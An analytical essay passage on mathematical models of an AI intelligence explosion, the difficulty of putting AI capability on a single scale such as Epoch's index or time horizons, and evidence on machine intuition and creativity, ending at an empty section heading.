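In the original, more detailed model, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that every four years a fixed community of computer scientists would double the computing power a dollar buys, and that a larger community would do so proportionately faster. He then imagined spending a constant sum each year on artificial computer scientists. Once their combined ability matched the human community's, the doubling time would fall from four years to two.

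In Solomonoff's calculation, the time until growth becomes infinite depends on the budget. If one year's spending at the starting price buys a workforce equal to the whole human community, it takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51. The smallest budget makes the wait less than five times as long as the largest, because feedback supplies most of the later growth.

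He did not expect the infinity to occur. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, and he thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. He called infinity "a bit high" but considered a hundredfold increase in the scientific community very likely within the eleven years. He compared the effect to a century's advances, such as relativity, the automobile and the laser, all arriving in one year.

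In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) modeled people and computers working together. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If only people contribute, at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. When he added a contribution from computers in proportion to their speed, computer speed in the model reached infinity in a finite time.

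This model is useful because it shows how late a runaway becomes visible. Suppose people alone would double computer speed every year. Five years before the infinity, the actual speed is only 3 per cent higher than steady doubling would have made it. Two years before, it is a third higher, and one year before, it is twice as high. An early S-curve can match an exponential just as closely, so an analyst could fit the same exponential trend to growth that will level off and growth that will run away.

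Moravec worried that his assumption was too generous, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He found that speed proportional to knowledge gave only exponential growth, while speed proportional to the square of knowledge gave a mathematical singularity, but he couldn't solve the cases in between. He returned to the problem four years later in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), where he wrote the exponent on knowledge as (n + 1)/n and found that knowledge becomes infinite at time n. An exponent of 1.1 gives a singularity at time 10, and an exponent of 1.01 gives one at time 100. (His unit of time is about one and a half times the first doubling time, so 10 units agree with the 15 doublings above.) As the exponent approaches 1, the date moves later, but any exponent above 1 still gives a singularity.

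### Kurzweil's A log A

A process can grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a definite date. A simple example is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate of A is then log A, which rises with A, but very slowly.

Under this equation, squaring A always takes the same time. If A goes from 10 to 100 in one year, it reaches 10,000 after two years, 100 million after three and 10<sup>16</sup> after four. Mathematicians call this a double exponential, because the exponent grows exponentially. A is finite at every date, although after ten years it would have 1,025 digits.

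Kurzweil, the person the public most associates with the singularity, preferred this kind of equation. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he noted that any power of knowledge above 1 leads to a mathematical singularity. But he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy, and thought his data matched a double exponential.

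Kurzweil justified the logarithm by comparing knowledge to a network. The network engineer Bob Metcalfe had proposed that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users, n. Kurzweil thought this was too high, because when the Internet doubles in size it becomes more useful to each person but not twice as useful. He suggested that its value to each user grows with log n, which makes the total value proportional to n log n. The growth equation would produce a mathematical singularity with Metcalfe's square but not with Kurzweil's logarithm.

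His argument from finite resources is weaker than it looks, because a double exponential also quickly passes any limit set by matter and energy. Finite resources are a reason to expect growth to stop at some point, whichever equation describes it before then. The data don't favour A log A in particular either, since Kurzweil's other model produces the same double exponential from rising spending.

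Ord reached the same equation independently and gives a general test. The time needed for a small gain in A is the gain divided by the speed of growth at that level. If these times add up to a finite total over all levels of A, that total is when A reaches infinity. The total is finite when the speed of growth is A<sup>1.1</sup> or A(log A)<sup>2</sup>, but not when it is A log A or A log A log(log A). Growth that is super-exponential but never reaches infinity is therefore confined to a narrow range between r = 1 and anything above it, and any duplication of effort could easily push a real process out of that range. Ord says he would have treated this range as a curiosity if AI improved continuously.

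### Why generation time matters

AI improves in steps. One system helps to build a successor, which can contribute only once it is built. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. He argues that models with continuous growth hide its importance, because they let every tiny gain feed back immediately.

If r = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1, then in continuous time A reaches infinity at time 1. In discrete steps, each generation adds the square of the current level, so A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. However fast the gains grow, A stays finite after any finite number of steps, because each step adds a finite amount.

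If each generation in this example takes three months, the doubling time falls from three months in the first step to about eight days in the fifth. There can't be a mathematical singularity because the generation time never changes, though the shrinking doubling time alone might suggest one. Ord shows that this doesn't depend on the jumps, since a smooth equation with a fixed delay in the feedback also never reaches infinity.

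To reach infinity by a definite date, a process has to complete infinitely many generations before then, so the generation times must shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on shrink towards zero too slowly, and their sum grows without limit. If the times are instead 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 years and so on, infinitely many generations fit into about 1.64 years.

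Ord proves that a mathematical singularity occurs if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains in A add up to infinity. The gains can shrink from one generation to the next, as long as their sum has no limit. Even very large gains cannot make up for generation times that add up to infinity.

He illustrates this with two loops. In the first, the nth generation takes time 1/n and multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. In the second, the nth generation takes slightly less time, 1/n<sup>1.01</sup>, and adds just 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a mathematical singularity, even though its gains are much smaller.

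But the loop that reaches infinity doesn't deserve more fear, because it grows far more slowly at first. If A starts at 1 and the first generation takes a year, both loops have completed four generations soon after the end of the second year. By then A has 620 digits in the loop that never reaches infinity and is about 3 in the loop that does. The second loop reaches its mathematical singularity after a century, and even after 90 years its A is only about 226. So whether a loop has a mathematical singularity is a poor guide to how much will change within a lifetime.

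### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time could get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that might improve AI differ in length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, improving the main training process takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. The loops that take seconds affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to stop producing gains unless the model itself also changes.

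Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can now take three months or more. Developers could shorten the loop by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Nobody knows how much either method can shorten it.

A floor on generation time changes the shape of the explosion but doesn't necessarily make it small. Suppose each generation doubles A, the first takes twelve months, and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, down to a floor of one month. Without the floor, A would reach infinity at the end of year 5.

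| End of year | Generations completed | A (starting at 1) | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | ×2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | ×2 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | ×4 |
| 4 | 7 | 128 | ×8 |
| 5 | 16 | 65,536 | ×512 |
| 6 | 28 | 268 million | ×4,096 |
| 7 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | ×4,096 |

Growth is super-exponential while the generations are getting shorter. Once they reach the floor, growth becomes exponential again, but A now increases 4,096-fold a year instead of doubling. Ord considers a sequence like this quite plausible: a period of exponential growth at the speed of human research, a super-exponential period as AI takes over the research, a much faster exponential, and finally a plateau. The faster exponential depends on each generation improving A by the same percentage. If each one added only a fixed amount, growth at the floor would be linear.

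He also warns against assuming that the plateau would be the greatest intelligence possible. Growth might stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. Explosions that begin with different systems could therefore end at different levels. The standard model can't represent such a plateau, because under its power law diminishing returns can slow the growth of A but never stop it.

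Ord stresses that none of this makes self-improvement safe or slow. In the example, a government trying to keep up would be helped little by the gain being 65,536-fold in five years rather than infinite. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, could be dangerous.

### What measurements of the loop can show

If feedback matters more than the curve, the next step is to measure it. But Ord points out that returns measured over a finite period cannot show whether a process will explode, because whether A reaches infinity depends on its whole trajectory, including the parts nobody has seen yet.

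Extending a measured value of r into the future is still extrapolation, although it extrapolates a cause of growth instead of the growth itself. Two loops could both have r = 1.1 for their first ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, before one drops to r = 0.9 because its researchers have used up the best ideas. Until then, every measurement of the two loops would agree. A loop with weak returns could also get past an obstacle and take off.

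Ord still counts measured returns above the threshold as evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as evidence against. But the measurements are rough, which makes it hard to tell which side of a sharp threshold the returns fall on. At r = 1.1 the second doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the first, and at r = 0.9 it takes 107 per cent as long. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to time both doublings to within a few per cent, using a measure of capability that may be unreliable.

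Ord also recommends looking at other evidence, such as whether the returns are rising or falling. The generation time may be easier to observe than r, because a developer knows when it started work on a model and when that model began to help with the next one. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

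## Whether capability can be put on one scale

Plotting AI capability as a curve or estimating its growth exponent requires a number for capability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any single number can represent intelligence, but researchers routinely give AI systems one, and it may still be useful. Its usefulness depends on whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, and on whether a gain of one unit means the same thing everywhere on the scale. There is good evidence that scores on different tests rise together, but poor evidence that one-unit gains are equivalent across the scale.

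### Scores that rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a common factor, a single underlying quantity, to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To look for a common factor in AI, researchers make a table of test scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. They calculate the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between models. If twelve tests were unrelated, the best total would capture little more than a twelfth of the variation, or about 8 per cent. If all twelve spaced the models identically, it would capture 100 per cent.

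*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the results of 96 configurations of recent models, each a model at one effort setting, on twelve tests of academic knowledge, coding, professional work and other skills. A single score captured 79 per cent of the variation in results, while random data of the same size would rarely exceed 15 per cent. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found 90 per cent for 19 models on five tests, and gives 40 to 60 per cent as the usual figure for people.

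These figures don't show that models have a single faculty of intelligence. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic all rise together, because older pupils have bigger feet and have learned more. A model's release date could play the same role as a pupil's age, since newer models tend to have better training and more computing power.

Two of the three studies therefore removed the trend over time. In the 19-model sample, this reduced the common factor's share from 90 to 77 per cent. Zhu used a slightly different measure, the main factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common, which fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of that fall is very uncertain (the 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33), but the common factor remained in both samples. Among models of the same age, those that do well on one test still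 tend to do well on the others.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this pattern into a single score. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that it combines 41 tests. A plain average wouldn't work, because nobody has run every model on every test, and the old tests are too easy for new models. Epoch uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability C on a test with difficulty D as:

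score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

A model's expected score on a test follows an S-curve as its capability rises. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope α sets how steeply scores rise around that point. Two tests in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from 20 to 80 per cent therefore takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

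Software then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. Models scored on both an old test and a new one let the software put the two tests on the same scale. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the test scores and the assumed S-curve.

The equation depends only on the difference between C and D, so it does not fix the scale's zero or the size of a point. Epoch sets both by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which published the original version of the method, gave GPT-5 a score of 2.65. So although 150 is 15 per cent more than 130, it would be meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

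Ho and colleagues accept that no single number fully describes a model. Some of Anthropic's Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, than their index predicts, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Greg Burnham of Epoch found a second component in nearly the same data, which combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics, and named it "Claudiness".

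To find out how much information a single number loses, Zhu predicted the scores on each of four tests of professional work from the other eleven tests. A simple average accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. Three factors had no advantage when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the data less well. A single number therefore loses some information about current models, but not much.

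*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* makes the stronger claim that models are becoming more specialised. On four tests, the common factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released after September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, too few to establish a trend. The paper's other evidence is an average correlation of −0.24 between the leftover scores on five tests once the common factor is removed. That correlation is mostly a result of arithmetic, because the factor weights the five tests almost equally. Each model's leftover scores must therefore add up to roughly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

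A more serious limitation is that all of these studies compare language models only with each other. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that people fit on one axis because their brains are similar, and that language models fit on a different axis because they too are similar to each other. It predicts that the common factor would be much weaker if people took the models' tests or models took people's IQ tests. So even an index that ranks models very well may have no proper place for a "human" mark.

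### One chess record, several curves

A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the models are. In chess, for example, a steady rise in Elo rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity called strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives those odds.

Imagine a chess program that starts level with an opponent who never improves. The program gains 100 Elo points a year, and no games are drawn.

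| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won | Average games per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 11 |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 101 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 1,001 |

Someone could use this one record to argue for steady progress (from the Elo lead), an explosion (from the odds of winning) or a plateau (from the share of games won). Ord complains that papers do something similar when they report that chess programs have improved only linearly, which is true of their Elo ratings but not of their odds.

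Strength comes closer than Elo to having a natural unit, because zero means always losing and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds against any opponent. But it measures winning, which isn't quite the same as being good at chess. The best programs now almost never lose to people, mostly because people make mistakes and the programs don't. Few players would conclude from this that the programs are infinitely better. Outside games, there may be no opponent to measure strength against.

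### Index points and task lengths

The same choice arises with AI in general. Epoch estimates that the best score on its index has risen linearly since 2024, by about 14 to 15 points a year. Over the same period, time horizons have doubled every few months.

Ho and colleagues found a formula that links the two. They fitted it to about 60 per cent of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest. With C on their original scale, the time horizon in minutes is:

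time horizon = e<sup>3.69C − 4.58</sup>

The index accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). GPT-4's score of 1.60 converts to a time horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 converts to about three hours. Adding 1.05 to the index multiplies the time horizon by 48, and adding another 1.05 would multiply it by 48 again. The same progress is linear on the index and exponential in the time horizon, so "exponential" describes the measure rather than intelligence itself. Similarly, in chess, equal gains in Elo rating multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by equal factors.

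The straight line isn't a more neutral description, because the S-curve in Epoch's formula determines how large each gain is. For a test with a slope of 1, going from 50 to 73 per cent counts as one unit, and so does going from 73 to 88 per cent. The scores don't require this. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted almost equally well. If researchers let every test have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

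Ho and colleagues found that progress on the capability index sped up from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the index may have come to favour what newer models do best. Many of the tests introduced since 2024 cover mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which are the strengths of those models, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older tests do. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive, since real progress could have sped up while the tests changed. The evidence for a speed-up isn't conclusive either. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it reported one 38 per cent of the time on average.

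The essay also argues against treating task length as capability. A slightly harder problem can take a person many times longer, so part of the exponential may come from how people slow down on hard tasks. One of its examples is the rise in time horizon from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

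Anything that more than doubles grows by more than its entire previous value, even if that sounds absurd. A company's sales do this when they rise from $293 million to $719 million, and that doesn't make dollars the wrong unit. The AI example shows that time horizons conflict with most people's sense of how much better the new model was, but not that this sense is a reliable measure.

### "5000 times more capable"

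O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, treat a measure that grows exponentially as if it were capability itself. They cite data showing that the length of task AI can complete with 80 per cent success doubles about every seven months, and infer that AI becomes more than three times as capable each year. Extending the trend, they expect AI in 2030 to be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times more capable than GPT-5.

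The multiplication is correct, since a little over twelve doublings take about seven years. The mistake is to replace "can complete tasks 5,000 times as long" with "is 5,000 times more capable". Suppose GPT-4 could complete one-minute tasks at the required success rate. The forecast would then be for a model that could complete 83-hour tasks, or about two weeks of work. That would be a huge advance, and a reader can picture it and later check whether it happened, but nobody knows how to check whether one machine is 5,000 times as capable as another.

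The paper also cites a framework covering ten areas of cognition, on which GPT-4 scores 27 per cent and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent. GPT-5 is about twice as capable as GPT-4 on that framework, whereas the extrapolation makes it 25 times as capable. If the conversion from task length to Epoch's index also works at 80 per cent success, a 5,000-fold increase in task length would be a gain of 2.3 units on the original version of the index, a little over twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

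O'Neill and colleagues warn that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks. This is a separate problem, because even if the trend held for every task in the economy, it would still be a trend in task length.

### When a measure goes to infinity

A change of scale can even create an infinity, as in Ord's example of the average time between failures. Suppose that a system fails every task at first and its success rate then rises by 12.5 percentage points a year. It completes half its tasks after four years, three-quarters after six and all of them after eight. The average number of tasks per failure is 1 at the start, 2 after four years, 4 after six and 8 after seven, and it becomes infinite at year 8. These figures match the hyperbola 8 ÷ (8 − t) in the first table of growth curves, even though the system's success rate rose in a straight line.

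Physicists call an infinity of this kind a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the choice of measurement. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole that contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that different coordinates remove it. No choice of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre of the black hole.

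Ord thinks time horizons are somewhat like the time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly, at any length. But it might still be uncreative or slow to learn from experience, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one has a mathematical singularity at year 8, reaching infinity then, the other does too. Tasks per failure and the percentage of tasks completed aren't similar, because tasks per failure can grow without limit but a percentage can't exceed 100.

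Whether capability grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. If a quantity grows as a double exponential, as in Kurzweil's A log A model, its logarithm grows exponentially. The logarithm of a quantity that grows exponentially is a straight line.

Changing the scale can change the growth exponent r without changing whether it is above or below 1. Suppose that dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>, and that another researcher reports the square of A instead. The new exponent is 1 + (r − 1)/2, so 1.1 becomes 1.05 and 0.9 becomes 0.95. The researchers agree about whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time, which requires an exponent above 1, but disagree about how strong the feedback is. If the second researcher reports the logarithm of A, the growth rate is no longer a power of the reported capability, and the exponents can't be compared.

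Ord's result is more useful for theory than for reading charts, because analysts have only a few years of data, and over that span the shape of the curve depends on the scale.

### What would favour one scale

Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm, so thermometers using them disagreed about the size of a degree. Scientists gradually resolved the disagreement by improving their instruments and their theory together, using fixed points such as the freezing and boiling of water. AI has few such fixed points, and the tests keep changing as the models improve.

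A stable link to something outside the tests, such as economic output, would be good evidence for a scale. If each doubling of the time horizon doubled the useful work a model could do, task length would be a sensible scale for economic purposes. If each doubling added the same amount of work, Epoch's index would be better. The link would have to hold for new models and in different occupations, since almost any two rising quantities can be matched after the fact.

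So far the link between measured capability and economic effects looks loose. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026. Over that time, studies by METR, the research organisation that measures them, put the effect of AI on software engineers' productivity somewhere between a 20 per cent loss and a 20 per cent gain, with many caveats. The essay still treats economic measures as the least bad, because people already know why they care about wages or unemployment. But these measures also give differing results. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while any effect on employment is hard to see.

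The speed of AI research is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than the size of the economy. The standard model of the feedback loop uses the AI's efficiency, which has a true zero and meaningful multiples. For example, a system that does the same work with half the computing power is twice as efficient.

Progress in AI capability is still hard to measure. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Their estimates for three families of Llama models range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, far too wide a range to locate a growth exponent near 1. Making a system ten times as efficient also doesn't make it ten times as capable. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not help much in fields where nobody can reliably score the answers.

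A more direct approach would be to give research teams models with different index scores and compare how long the same projects take. If every ten points doubled research speed, a linear rise in Epoch's index would mean exponential growth in research speed, but if every ten points added a fixed number of completed projects per year, research speed would also rise linearly.

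## Whether intuition and creativity can be measured

Researchers can plot progress only on tasks they can score, which favours tasks with an answer key or a program that checks the work. But a scientist also has to sense which problem deserves a year of effort, distrust a result before knowing what is wrong with it, and occasionally think of something nobody has tried. Some critics hold that this kind of judgement, taste and originality matters most in research, and that nobody can score it well. If these critics are right, every measured ability could rise steeply while the abilities that self-improvement depends on did not improve.

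Kelly made an early version of this complaint when he wrote that AI experts had no measure of intelligence and that only the resources put into AI were growing exponentially. But an ability that nobody has measured may have improved as fast as the measured ones. Anyone who claims that machines lack intuition or creativity needs evidence, and gathering it would be a kind of measurement.

### Intuition as recognition

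In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described expert intuition as an immediate response to a situation, without applying rules or comparing options. They doubted that rule-following computers could match it. To demonstrate this intuition, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The addition left him little capacity to calculate moves, so his results mostly measured his intuition.

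In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein adopted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer. Nurses in one study could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers eventually identified the cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature, and researchers later built a training programme on them. The blood tests showed whether the nurses were right even before anyone had identified the cues.

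Kahneman and Klein think skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable cues and enough practice to learn them. Chess and firefighting meet these conditions, but picking shares and making long-term political forecasts do not, although experienced people can feel very sure of their judgements there too. Outcomes are therefore a much better measure of intuition than confidence, which is a poor one.

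### Networks with the search switched off

Game-playing programs allow a cleaner version of Kaplan's test because engineers can switch off the calculation. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go, combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses those suggestions to explore how the game might continue. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a tournament in which the network also played alone, making its first-choice move each turn.

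The raw network reached an Elo rating of 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, which defeated the European champion in 2015 using search, was rated 3,144, so the raw network should win about three games in eight against it. The full AlphaGo Zero system reached 5,185, so the ratings favor it over its own raw network by about 200,000 to 1.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to build a chess player that doesn't use search. They had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They then trained a network on these 15 billion estimates. To play, the network predicts a value for each legal move and picks the move with the highest value, without examining the opponent's replies.

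The table gives their tournament ratings for chess programs, and Silver and colleagues' ratings for Go. The two games have separate scales.

| Program | Game | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (network that picks moves) | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (network that picks moves) | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Chess | 2,299 | – |
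| Stockfish 16 (50 milliseconds a move) | Chess | – | 2,711 |

Even in chess, a rating describes results against particular opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. In *CHSM8* (2026), two chess models rated just above 2,000 against Stockfish both lose to one rated 1,890.

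Newer networks also play strong chess without search. *CHSM8* rates the best recent ones at 2,230 to 2,580 against Stockfish. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one that plays at grandmaster level by choosing each move in a single pass. Researchers have therefore measured machine intuition in games and found it to be very good.

But this intuition came from deliberation. AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to predict the moves its search selected, and the improved network then made the next search stronger. The chess network learned from Stockfish, which also searches. Both networks had a huge amount of practice with reliable feedback, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions require. It is less clear where a machine would get such practice in a field with no final score.

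Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but researchers can make them answer immediately. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025). He found that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the mathematics problems that would take a typical entrant in an American school competition 3.5 minutes. This time horizon had been doubling about every nine months. Greenblatt had a model estimate the human times, so the figures are rough.

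A network can carry out several hidden steps of calculation in one pass, so an immediate answer may not come from recognition. Greenblatt's test measures what a model can do quickly and without explanation, which fits the Dreyfus brothers' description of intuition better than Simon's.

In chess, AI currently plays better by quick judgement than by reasoning in words. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that no language model is known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. A specialised network can play like a grandmaster without any such reasoning.

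### Novelty, value and tests of creativity

The philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and distinguished three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an accepted style or set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible, as when mathematicians gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

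She also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A pupil who rediscovers a theorem is creative in the first sense only. The distinction matters for language models because it is hard to tell whether an idea was already in their training data.

Some tests of creativity have right answers. In the Remote Associates Test, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, a person sees three words, such as "dive", "light" and "rocket", and looks for a word that goes with all of them. Few people quickly find "sky", but everyone accepts it. The test is easy to score because it measures whether people can find a link that already exists in the language, not whether they can produce an idea that would be new to everyone.

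Tests of divergent thinking have no single correct answer. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list uses for an ordinary object such as a brick. Raters count the uses and the different categories they fall into, and judge how original each use is. In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. A program uses the way words occur in text to estimate how far apart two words are in meaning, and averages this distance over the 21 pairs formed by the first seven valid words.

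A person's high score is modest evidence of creative ability elsewhere, but the same score may mean much less for a machine. A program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary would do well on the second test without having any ideas. A person needs some imagination to list many uses for a brick, while a model needs only a little more computing, and many such lists are on the Internet. The tests are also a poor measure of whether ideas are valuable, since someone might think of forty unusual uses for a brick that aren't worth trying.

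### Research ideas, before and after the work

A more relevant test is to ask a model for research ideas. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 natural language processing researchers, who wrote one each, with ideas on the same topics from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model rewrote all the proposals in a common style to hide their origin, and 79 researchers reviewed them blind.

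On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the human ideas an average of 4.84 for novelty and the AI ideas 5.64. The AI average rose to 5.81 when one of the researchers chose the best proposals from the system's output. Reviewers thought the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the human writers came up with their ideas specifically for the study, so they may not have offered their best.

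The reviewers were predicting how good each project would be. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), by the same three authors, tested those predictions by having 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, and the human ideas ended up ahead on many measures.

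This is good evidence for the critics, because an apparent lead in creativity disappeared once people carried out the proposals. It also shows that creativity in research can be measured, though doing so takes several thousand hours. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest why the first round of reviews was misleading. Reviewers rarely learn how the proposals they rate would have turned out, so they get little chance to train their intuition. Both studies used a 2024 system, so they don't show how current models would do.

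Another problem, repetition, appears only when a model produces many ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and found that only about 200 were distinct. Different models also give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Wenger and Kenett, in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), gave standard creativity tests to people and to many models, and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's.

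A model could therefore beat the average researcher on a single idea while a thousand copies of it added little. Such duplication lowers the exponent λ in the feedback-loop equation. If only distinct ideas counted, getting 200 from 4,000 attempts would correspond to a λ of about 0.64. This figure is only an illustration, because new ideas were becoming rarer as the list grew, and better prompts might have produced more variety. Still, a laboratory that plans to run a million artificial researchers has a strong reason to measure how often they produce the same idea.

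### Open problems as a test

Defenders of the curve can reply that ratings and word lists are poor substitutes for discovery. If a machine solves a problem that experts could not solve, it has produced something new and valuable, whatever its score on a creativity test. Mathematics is the best place to look for such discoveries, because a program can check every logical step of a proof written in the language Lean.

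A correct proof may not be new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős problems, didn't know about. This literature search was useful, but it produced no new proofs.

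Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more careful test. Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems (as of August 2026) that he considered important and difficult. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no Internet access, and must produce a proof or disproof that passes Lean's checks. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

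Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath's hardest tier, where the people who set the problems already knew the answers. Its score of 3 per cent here supports the critics' suspicion that AI can improve rapidly on tests with known answers while performing much worse on original work.

The size of the gap depends partly on the budget. In further attempts with more money and varied software, Astra solved three more problems, each at a cost of over $300. It also solved one of the original two in all six attempts and the other in all four, so those successes weren't lucky guesses. But the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, and 172 attempts at other problems in the set failed.

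Lean also makes the test harder. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version that others made took 1.2 million lines. A model could find the decisive idea, but the money allotted to it could run out before it finished writing the proof in Lean.

### The 722 manuscripts

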